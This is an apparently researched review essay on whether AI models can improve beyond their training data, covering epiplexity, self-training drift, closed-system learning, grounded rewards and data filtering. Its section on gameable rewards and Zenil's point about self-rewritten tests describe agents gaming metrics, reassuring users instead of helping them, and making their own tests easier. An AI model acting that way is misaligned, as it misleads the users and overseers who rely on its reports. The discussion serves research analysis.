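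Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that the training method is also a short program, while AlphaZero's network contains tens of millions of numbers. Another short program would play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. For a player with unlimited time, then, the best strategy contains very little information. AlphaZero's network is a large and imperfect substitute for this calculation, which would take too long to run.

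None of this violates the data-processing inequality. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so perfect play is the most that computation can achieve there. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts that different methods can make different parts of the same information accessible.

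It is less clear how far the AlphaZero example extends. The rules of chess fully define the game, and AlphaZero had them exactly right. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in fundamental physics, applies similar reasoning to simulations. A program that simulates particle collisions turns structure implicit in a theory into a form that a learner with limited computing can use. This works only as far as the theory is right. If a simulated liver lacked an important enzyme, an AI could practise on it for 13 days and still be wrong about how real livers work.

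### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from data. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

The argument starts by describing the data in two parts: a program that captures the regular patterns, like the rule for addition, and a remainder that the program fails to predict, like the list of wrong sums. A longer program is worth having only if it shortens the remainder by more than the length it adds.

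Finzi and colleagues then impose a time limit T on the program. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they take the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to store the data X using the program's predictions. If P* is the winning program, its length |P*| is the epiplexity of the data. The remainder, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which is how random the data look to an observer with that much time.

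Epiplexity is high only when data contain a lot of pattern that takes a long program to capture. A million coin flips have almost none, because no program can do better than guess, and the same is true of a million alternating zeros and ones, because a tiny program predicts them all. Finzi and colleagues estimated that web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small greyscale pictures. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random pixel detail.

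Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quick method is to plot a model's loss during training and measure the area between the curve and the final loss. If loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is half a million bits, a rough estimate of how much structure the model absorbed. A more rigorous method, in which one model learns from another's output, usually gives an estimate several times smaller but tends to rank datasets similarly.

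Computation can add information because the observer's time is limited. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could store a million of these bits as a 256-bit seed and the generator, but to an observer with limited time they look like a million random bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that such a program increases apparent randomness almost as much as possible and creates almost no epiplexity. The classical limit therefore fails for real observers, but the information added in this case is noise, which a learner can't use.

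### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours' states. There are 256 possible rules. They took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They then estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows.

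| Rule | Next state of a cell | Model's loss | Epiplexity | Apparent randomness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbour is on | Kept falling as training went on | High | Medium |

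An observer with unlimited computing would learn nothing new from the last row under any of these rules, because it could compute that row from the first. The models had to find shortcuts. Rule 15 has an easy one, since 48 steps move the original pattern 48 places along. The models found no shortcut for rule 30. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a model can predict part of the outcome by learning how these patterns behave.

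Rules 30 and 54 apply nearly the same logic and take the same amount of compute to run, but Rule 30 produced noise, while Rule 54 produced patterns a model could learn. Whether computation produces useful training data therefore depends on which computation is run.

In another experiment, the researchers hid up to five cells of the starting row from the model and ran rule 30 for only four steps. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule, but the model had to work out which hidden values fitted the cells it had seen so far. The model's loss settled at the number of hidden bits, the theoretical minimum, and its epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden. So a model trained only to predict can acquire a skill that the process behind the data never used. Quoting the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where a reader has to solve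 the crime to predict the murderer's name, even though the author can pick the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

Merely rearranging data can have a similar effect. The team trained models on the same chess games, with either the moves or the final board given first. The board-first order is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. It also had higher epiplexity, except when the models had very little compute. After brief further training, models that had learned from the board-first order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was likely to win.

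### What epiplexity does not measure

These experiments counter the claim that computation can never give a learner anything new, but they are weaker evidence that it can give a learner something worth knowing. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure helps with any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about rule 54 without getting better at medicine.

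Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth. A simulation of false physics could contain as much structure as a simulation of real physics, and a model would learn either. Krestnikov's models likewise learned a consistent false arithmetic as readily as the true one.

More computing can also make epiplexity fall. In another experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, models that predicted the last row directly learned more about the travelling patterns as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, a model that wrote out 16 intermediate stages suddenly did better overall, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned just to run the rule. A very powerful AI might therefore need fewer learned shortcuts in some fields, but Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in natural data.

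The mathematics also proves less than the experiments suggest. The theorem about pseudorandom generators concerns only apparent randomness. For structure, the team proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That minimum rate is very slow, and the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The evidence that simple rules can generate large amounts of learnable structure comes from AlphaZero and from experiments with small models.

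### What a closed system would need

AlphaZero could improve on its own because the result of a chess game is unambiguous. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks what it would take for an AI to improve in the same way at anything that people do with language. Schaul imagines an agent that learns partly from its own outputs, in a closed system that receives no new information from outside. An observer outside the system judges how well the agent is doing but cannot tell it, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in for the observer's judgement, such as a scoring program built into the system at the start.

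Schaul argues that such an agent can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches what the observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power.

Without feedback, the agent would change but not necessarily improve. The feedback must also keep matching the observer's judgement as the agent grows more capable. For example, if a scoring program gives slightly higher scores to confident answers, a weak agent may still improve by being right more often, but a stronger one may learn that sounding certain earns more points than checking its facts. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to correct the agent's behaviour, and the system has no way to correct the scores themselves.

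An agent also needs to try a wide range of things, because even perfect feedback applies only to what it tries. A judge who could rank every chess opening correctly would not help a player who only ever used one. AlphaZero addressed this by adding random noise to its choice of moves. The problem is harder for an agent that learns from its own writing, because its output can become less varied or drift, and the agent then trains on that output.

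Schaul mostly sets the third condition aside, on the grounds that computing power may keep growing exponentially. That is a large assumption for an argument about what computation can achieve. In the rule 30 experiment with hidden cells, the computing needed for training grew exponentially with the number of cells hidden. If each added bit doubles the computing a problem requires, doubling the world's computing power lets us handle only one more bit. Progress on such problems depends on finding shortcuts, which may not exist.

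The data-processing inequality also applies to the feedback condition. A program can correctly score whether a new compound harms the liver only if someone has already put enough information about livers and compounds into the system. Schaul acknowledges that feedback places a heavy burden on whoever sets up the system. For questions about the outside world, the claim that a closed system can master "any" capability therefore applies only where the answers follow from what its builders supplied.

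### A closed system for mathematics

Schaul's main example avoids this difficulty. The observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when Schaul wrote. The closed system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a program that checks proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list for lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians use to prove larger ones.

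The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It may also formulate its own statements, prove them and add them to the list of lemmas. Lemmas earn nothing directly, so the agent cannot score by proving trivial results, but a good lemma makes other proofs easier. Over time the agent might learn to break hard theorems into parts, write reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of the collection. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

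The proof checker's feedback stays reliable however clever the agent becomes. The scheme is less convincing on coverage, because lemmas useful for the original collection may not lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul concedes in a footnote that mathematics is not fully representative, since verifiable proofs avoid most of the feedback problem.

### Language games

For everything else, Schaul proposes language games, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each of his games is a set of rules that a programmer could write as code for an exchange between one or more players, plus a score for each player at the end. In a bargaining game, for example, two copies of a model might divide some books and hats. Each copy is privately told what the items are worth to it, and its score is the total value of the items it gets. Such games can supply endless new text, with scores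 for each conversation.

No single game would be enough, because the two bargainers might develop a private code and score highly without learning anything about negotiating with people. Schaul therefore wants many narrow games, since it is easier to write a reliable score for each than one score for everything people value. A higher-level critic would decide which games to keep. It could judge whether a game had done more good than harm after the agent had played it for a while, which should be easier than marking every sentence correctly. The agent might also invent new games for itself.

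This shifts the feedback problem to the choice of games, because something still has to recognize which games make the agent better in the observer's sense. When the agent chooses its own games, Schaul leaves open whether a substitute signal, such as the agent's rate of learning, would keep the process varied and directed at that improvement.

Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing method of training language models provided enough feedback for this kind of open-ended learning. Next-token prediction compares the model's predictions with real text, but it corresponds only loosely to what people want from a model and cannot guide it beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but collecting them brings outside input into a system meant to be closed. Developers can train a second model to imitate the raters and include it in the closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit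 that model's mistakes, and the imitation is least reliable on answers unlike those the raters saw. The essayist Gwern's case for training models on their old outputs faces the same problem, because someone or something must decide which outputs to keep.

Schaul still concludes that open-ended improvement in a closed system is possible in principle. But he expects the builders of a superintelligence to check the process continually and intervene during training, so the system would no longer be closed.

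## The view that improvement needs correction from outside the model

Schaul expects the builders of a superintelligence to keep checking and adjusting it as a precaution. Others think outside correction is necessary, because without it nothing would make a later version of a model better than an earlier one. One form of this view rests on a mathematical argument about models that learn from their own output. The other comes from reinforcement learning researchers, who want AI to learn from the results of its own actions.

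### A model that copies itself

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers a model trained only to predict text written by its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor answers a certain question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. As in ordinary pretraining, the new model minimizes its loss by copying its predecessor exactly, including those proportions, whether A is right or wrong.

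In general, if Q stands for the old model's probabilities and R for the successor's,

average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the old model's text, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor's predictions differ from the old model's probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so perfect self-training leaves the model as it was.

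Real training uses a limited sample, so the proportions of answers can shift by chance. If the old model answers the question 100 times, it may give A 74 times, and the successor then starts from 74%. Zenil measures the remaining variety by the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 at the start. Two random draws from a sample of N answers pick the same item with probability 1/N, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two fresh answers from the old model. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N. With 100 answers per generation, it falls from 0.42 to about 0.15 after 100 generations and to below 0.003 after 500.

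Eventually the model gives only one of the two answers. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. A's expected share stays at 70% throughout, so the model has a 70% chance of settling on A and a 30% chance of settling on B. A model that was right 70% of the time ends up either always right or always wrong on this question, and on average its accuracy has not improved.

The calculation describes repeated sampling, and Zenil warns that it does not describe neural network training in general. An earlier version of the paper claimed to prove that models inevitably degenerate as the share of outside data falls to zero. The current version claims only that a model that copies itself stays the same, that a model that learns from samples of its own output drifts, and that neither process tends to improve the model.

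### How small the outside share can be

Now suppose that each round of training mixes in something from outside. Let P be the probabilities that an outside reference gives to the possible answers, Q(t) the model's probabilities in round t, and a the weight of the reference. Then

Q(t+1) = (1 − a)Q(t) + aP

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − a)(Q(t) − P)

so each round multiplies the gap between model and reference by 1 − a. If the reference gives the right answer 90% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. With a at 1%, one round narrows it to 39.6 points. If the weight changes from round to round, the gap that remains after n rounds is the original gap times (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ).

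| Rounds completed | Gap left with a = 1% | Gap left with a = 1/(t+1) | Gap left with a = 1/(t+1)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 50.1% |

The outside share can shrink to zero and still remove the original error, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If rounds are counted from t = 1, the weights 1/(t+1) give the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving 1/(n+1) after n rounds, which goes to zero. The weights 1/(t+1)² also shrink to zero, but they give 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which never falls below one half. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.65, so the total correction in the second case is too small to remove the original error.

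A tiny outside share can get lost in chance variation. Zenil shows that the error still vanishes if the number of outside examples per round keeps growing, even as their share falls. With the weights 1/(t+1), the outside share in round 999 is one in a thousand. A training set of 10,000 examples would then contain about ten from outside, and a set of a million would contain about a thousand. Human text could therefore become a very small part of training data without losing its influence, provided the amount in each round kept growing.

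The model's weakness as an account of superintelligence is that P stays fixed and Q only approaches it. If P is the human record, the process ends with an AI that matches the record, including its mistakes. For the AI to go further, P would have to come from something more accurate than human experts, such as measurements they haven't made. Also, much outside correction does not come as extra text.

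### Selection supplies a direction

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation correctly 30% of the time. A checking program keeps every correct solution and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it keeps 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so a successor that copies the kept solutions is right 81% of the time. Another round brings this to about 98%, although the model wrote every solution itself. If the program kept solutions at random, the successor would stay at 30%. If it kept wrong solutions twice as often as right ones, the successor would fall to 18%.

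The loss formula still holds, with the selected text in place of the raw text. The successor copies the selected text, and any improvement comes from the selection. This is why Zenil does not consider a high proportion of machine-written text a problem in itself. A proof checker, a running program or a laboratory measurement can reject a model's mistakes even if people wrote almost none of the model's training data.

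Zenil also tested the idea on 48 sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by a hidden rule. A program received the first eight digits of a sequence and picked a rule that fitted them. In each of 14 rounds, it received one more digit and could change its choice. In the closed version, the new digit came from the rule the program had picked. In two other versions, it came from the true rule, at a random position in one and at the position where the program was least certain in the other.

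The closed version ended up predicting 54% of further digits correctly, barely better than guessing, and found the true rule for one sequence. The program reached 99% and found 42 of the 48 rules when it received true digits at random positions, and it found all 48 when the true digits were at the most uncertain positions. In every version the chosen rule matched all the digits the program had accepted, so checking internal consistency would not have revealed which versions were improving.

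This result was nearly guaranteed, because many rules fit the same eight digits and only the versions with true digits received more information about which one was right. The experiment illustrates the data-processing inequality well but is weak evidence about large language models. Another of Zenil's experiments gives some support to the view that computation can produce knowledge. It kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let programs search a growing list of candidate rules. The best method predicted 75% of the next 64 digits, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits. More searching got more out of the same evidence, although the researchers had put the true rule on the list.

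Some popular versions of the argument go much further. *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) argues that language strictly limits the kind of knowledge a model can acquire, because text describes the world without giving access to the causes behind it. Mathematics is a difficulty for this claim, since a proof is a text that a reader can check without looking at the world. Zenil does not make this claim, and allows that a neural network might learn to build and test explanations by itself.

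### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the practice of reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton helped found the field. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind and has since left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the same idea.

They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. A fixed method of producing synthetic data would help only for a while, because a stronger model soon learns all it can from that method. They want data that improves along with the learner. A chess program that plays against itself gets this automatically, because its opponent is always as strong as it is.

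Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

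Silver and Sutton contrast this with training on human ratings, in which an expert reads a model's answer and judges whether it is good. They call this "human prejudgement" because the rater decides before anyone has acted on the answer. A stomach specialist in 1980 would probably have marked down an answer that recommended antibiotics for ulcers, and training would have taught the model not to give it. The same answer would have scored well in a trial that counted healed ulcers.

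They call this kind of signal a grounded reward, meaning one that comes from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion of the written instructions.

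Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An AI trained on the best human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results, so Silver and Sutton expect an AI that doesn't test its ideas against the world to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

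The history supports a weaker conclusion. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had recorded. He needed the observations, but he didn't have to make them himself. An AI might likewise find new laws in measurements that people have made but never fully analysed, as defenders of the human record hope.

Their claim that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing" looks less certain now that OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling much faster, for reasons the company has not disclosed. But this bears only indirectly on their main point, since a lower loss doesn't show that a model has learned anything beyond what is in its training text.

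### Slow and rare rewards

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. If each result had taken a day to arrive, playing the games in sequence would have taken about 120,000 years. With 44,000 copies playing in parallel, it would have taken less than three years. Parallel trials can work for software or small chemical samples, but not for one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, an agent that learns to reduce global warming from measurements of carbon dioxide. There is only one atmosphere, and it responds over years, to everyone else's emissions as well as to the agent's actions. Schaul warns that feedback can be too sparse, too noisy or too delayed to learn from, and a reward based on carbon dioxide levels is probably all three.

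Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time. A new drug would still need trials in patients, and they suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. They also describe ways to learn more from each trial. An agent can build a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, use it to plan, and correct it when a prediction is wrong. It can also learn to estimate the final result from an intermediate stage, as a chess player knows that losing a queen for nothing is bad long before the game ends. Both methods reduce the number of real trials needed, but their predictions are least reliable for actions unlike any the agent has tried, where discoveries are most likely.

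A separate difficulty is that an agent learns almost nothing if it succeeds only once in a billion attempts. AlphaZero could start without human games because even random chess moves produce some wins. Random typing practically never proves a theorem, and AlphaProof started with 100,000 human proofs.

Sutton criticizes language models for learning what a person would say next instead of how the world works. Patel (2025), who interviewed Sutton on his podcast, responds in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks the criticism identifies real gaps, but he sees imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous, with pretraining giving the later learning a useful start. He therefore compares human text to fossil fuels, a necessary intermediate stage on the way to something else.

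This objection applies less to the paper than to Sutton's harsher remarks about language models. Silver and Sutton credit human data with giving AI its breadth, and their argument is about where further improvement will come from. If pretraining is the first stage, human text determines how soon an agent can start learning from experience, but not necessarily how much it can eventually learn.

### Rewards that an agent can game

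A tutor program that learns from exam results might drill its pupils on past papers, and a fitness assistant that learns from step counts might score highest when a user shakes the tracker. A more capable agent is likely to find more of these shortcuts.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to user feedback. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the agent would learn from that score. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would change how it calculates the score in response. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise targets once they notice others gaming them, and they concede that it does not guarantee success.

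Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such systems follow human wishes. The adjustable reward doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can also learn to game user satisfaction. For example, reassuring people about their health may take less effort than improving it.

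The same weakness limits what an agent can discover. Under this proposal, users judge results, which is better than judging plans, but they can correct only the faults they notice. An agent that learned to report whichever measurements pleased its users would produce convincing findings instead of true ones. Grounded rewards let an agent discover more than it could with human ratings, but the person who interprets the measurements can still limit what it discovers.

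### What counts as outside

Zenil argues that a model needs outside correction to improve, while Schaul argues that a closed system can in principle improve without limit. These claims conflict much less than they seem to, because Zenil and Schaul use "closed" differently. Schaul imagines a machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis that includes a proof checker, and he calls the whole system closed. Zenil would call it open, because the checker can reject a proof no matter how confident the model is in it.

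| Arrangement | Closed according to Schaul? | Closed according to Zenil? | What both would expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model learns to copy its own text | Yes | Yes | No improvement |
| A program plays chess against itself | Yes | No, because fixed rules decide who won | Better chess |
| A model writes proofs for a proof checker | Yes | No, because the checker is independent of the model | Better proofs |
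| A model learns from measurements of its experiments | No | No | Better knowledge of whatever it measures |

Schaul treats the whole machine as the system, including every program its builders installed, and asks whether new information enters it from outside. Zenil treats only what the model has learned as inside, and asks whether anything else can overrule the model. A proof checker can therefore be an outside check in Zenil's sense and still be part of a closed system in Schaul's. Silver and Sutton also count AlphaProof's exchanges with its proving system as experience, though these involve no information from the physical world.

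Each boundary is useful for a different purpose. For a question about livers, it matters most whether new information about livers comes in, and even a flawless proof checker supplies none. A question about prime numbers requires no observation, so it matters whether something reliably catches the model's mistakes. Zenil adds that real data can also fail to correct a model. Even a large body of human text from outside the model would change it very little if the text only repeated what the model already represents.

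### The disagreement that remains

People disagree about how much a model can learn from fixed checks. Schaul hopes that a large collection of narrow games, each with its own reliable score, could eventually cover most of what people do with language. Zenil doubts that a fixed score can guide open-ended science. Someone investigating an unfamiliar process has to help create the tests their work must pass, by deciding what to measure, which instruments to build, and whether an apparent pattern is only a fault in the instrument.

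An AI that creates its own tests may also weaken them. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Zenil points out that this assumes the machine can keep recognizing real improvement while it changes itself. If it also rewrites its tests, it may appear to improve because the tests have become easier. Zenil would let an AI revise its tests as long as each revision passes another test that the AI isn't rewriting at the same time. It is unclear how to arrange this across all of science.

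Zenil's thesis could also become true by definition, since anyone can call whatever guided a successful system an outside check. To avoid this, Zenil describes a system that would count against the thesis. It would learn only to match its own output, without independent evaluation or an equivalent way of building and testing explanations, yet keep making discoveries that outsiders can confirm, in fields that are changing.

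A model that selects among its own answers by its own judgement is a harder case for the thesis. In the example with equations, the calculation is the same whether the filter is a separate program or part of the model. If the model accepts its correct solutions more often than its wrong ones, its successor improves. The calculation doesn't show whether a model can judge its solutions that well, or whether it would approve the same mistakes it makes when writing them.

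## Can a model be more accurate than the text it learned from?

If independent errors cancel, a model that only imitates people should sometimes do better than all of them, even without an outside check. Chess is a good test of this because the same rating scale applies to the players and the model that copies them.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from Lichess. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300, and the third's up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record. They were not given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings, and a model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move. The first two models still reached a rating of around 1500,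 well above any player they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players in its training data.

The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. At temperature 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time, just as the weak players do. At temperature 0.5, the best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the six blunders together get 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the model finds the best move 73% of the time. Near temperature zero, the model almost always finds it. Lowering the temperature therefore turns imitation into a majority vote, and the reasoning of the jury theorem applies.

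Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that perfectly imitates its teachers cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1 if they all face the same positions equally often, because its average result is then the average of theirs. In their experiments, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in a typical position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the way weak players tend to play sensibly for most of the game and then lose by blundering, with different players making different blunders.

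If all of the 60% had made the same blunder, a low temperature would make the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' games were less varied, which fits this explanation. The evidence for it is still fairly thin. It comes from three sets of games and covers only positions common enough to recur, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The level of play is also modest, since Lichess gives every newcomer a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

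### Experts who know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with facts instead of chess. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this invented world. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made their mistakes independently, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' mistakes were spread across many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually still the most common one.

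Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues looked for another way a model could be more accurate than the experts it learned from. This can happen if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose only one person in ten knows the truth about some disease, but those who know it write about it 20 times as often as the others. Then 69% of the text on the disease is right, even though 90% of people are wrong about it. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. However, the experts' errors appear to have been independent here too, so the experiment did not directly test shared misconceptions.

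In the hardest version, no expert knew the answers. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, and the model had to say where the film's director was born. A model with 1 billion parameters had learned almost all the separate facts but answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a crude method that guessed from which names appeared together. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%. This result gives some support to the hope that a model can combine what different people know, but it also shows that a model can store two facts without being able to connect them reliably.

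### Useful text among junk

In these experiments, the model had many chances to learn each fact. On the web, a useful fact may appear on only a few pages among millions of product listings.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the resulting loss. They trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of fact each model had stored. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when each appeared 100 times. They then mixed in junk text, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that any one of them would rarely appear even once.

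| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk at 100 meetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | about 5% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | about 33% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | about 77% |
| Seven-eighths junk, with a marker on useful text | 100 | about 50% |
| Seven-eighths junk, with a marker on useful text | 300 | about 100% |
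| Seven-eighths repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | about 100% |

Junk text did the most harm when it looked exactly like the useful text and never repeated. Allen-Zhu and Li marked each useful biography with a special token at the start. They did not tell the model what the token meant, but the model learned to give priority to text that carried it.

Extra training does not always make up for junk in the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found a threshold in the share of biographies needed for learning. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. At a 20% share, a smaller model memorized almost nothing even after training on each biography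 about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to models' limited capacity. Training uses that capacity wherever it lowers the average loss most, and learning facts from a small part of the text lowers it less than learning another pattern in general prose. Once that part's share of the text or the model itself is large enough, storing the facts lowers the loss more, and the model learns most of them at once. This threshold matters because developers' best sources are often a tiny share of the training text. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The required share falls as models grow, though, and Gu and colleagues also got small models to learn the facts by showing them fewer biographies more often.

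Larger models are also better at handling obvious rubbish. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, using up to eight times as much shuffled text as real text. This hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but models with 330 million parameters, when trained long enough, did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled text still keeps related words together, such as "France" and "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris". They measured loss on general text, so the result doesn't show that large models keep rare facts equally well.

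### What a source label changes

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a web address could serve as their marker, and later researchers tested this on real pages. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each page's address before its text needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not help. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that topic labels were as useful as domain names.

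A likely explanation, from Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond URLs*, is that labels have to be detailed. A quality score rounded to one of three levels made no difference, while the same score in steps of a tenth saved as much training as the web address did. Using both together brought no lasting extra gain. The final differences were small, with average scores over nine tests of 47.7% for models trained with addresses and 46.7% for those trained without. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm. In its experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, apparently because they had learned to depend on the label for context.

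Labels therefore make learning somewhat faster, but those who defend training on flawed text need a stronger result. None of these experiments on web pages tested whether a model learned to believe an accurate site over an inaccurate one when the two disagreed.

### How filtering works

Most developers remove pages before training, starting with simple rules, rather than leaving the sorting to the model. Mohri and colleagues applied several standard filters to raw Common Crawl pages and measured how much text remained after each.

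| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Pages that a classifier recognizes as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

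Deduplication removes copies of the same page, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that it misses lightly altered copies and reworded templates.

A quality classifier is a small program that has learned from examples to recognize good pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Fan and colleagues used, a large language model rated 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A classifier that needs much less computing power learned to predict those ratings, scored the rest of the collection, and kept pages that scored 3 or higher. Some newer classifiers learn from test results instead of ratings. Developers train models on different samples of pages, see which samples raise test scores, and look for more pages like those.

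Patel and Han found that better public text, much of it produced with such filters, increased efficiency 12.0-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. The two gains were nearly independent. Adding the separate effects of text and design accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a 2019 design benefited from 2025 text almost as much as a modern one did.

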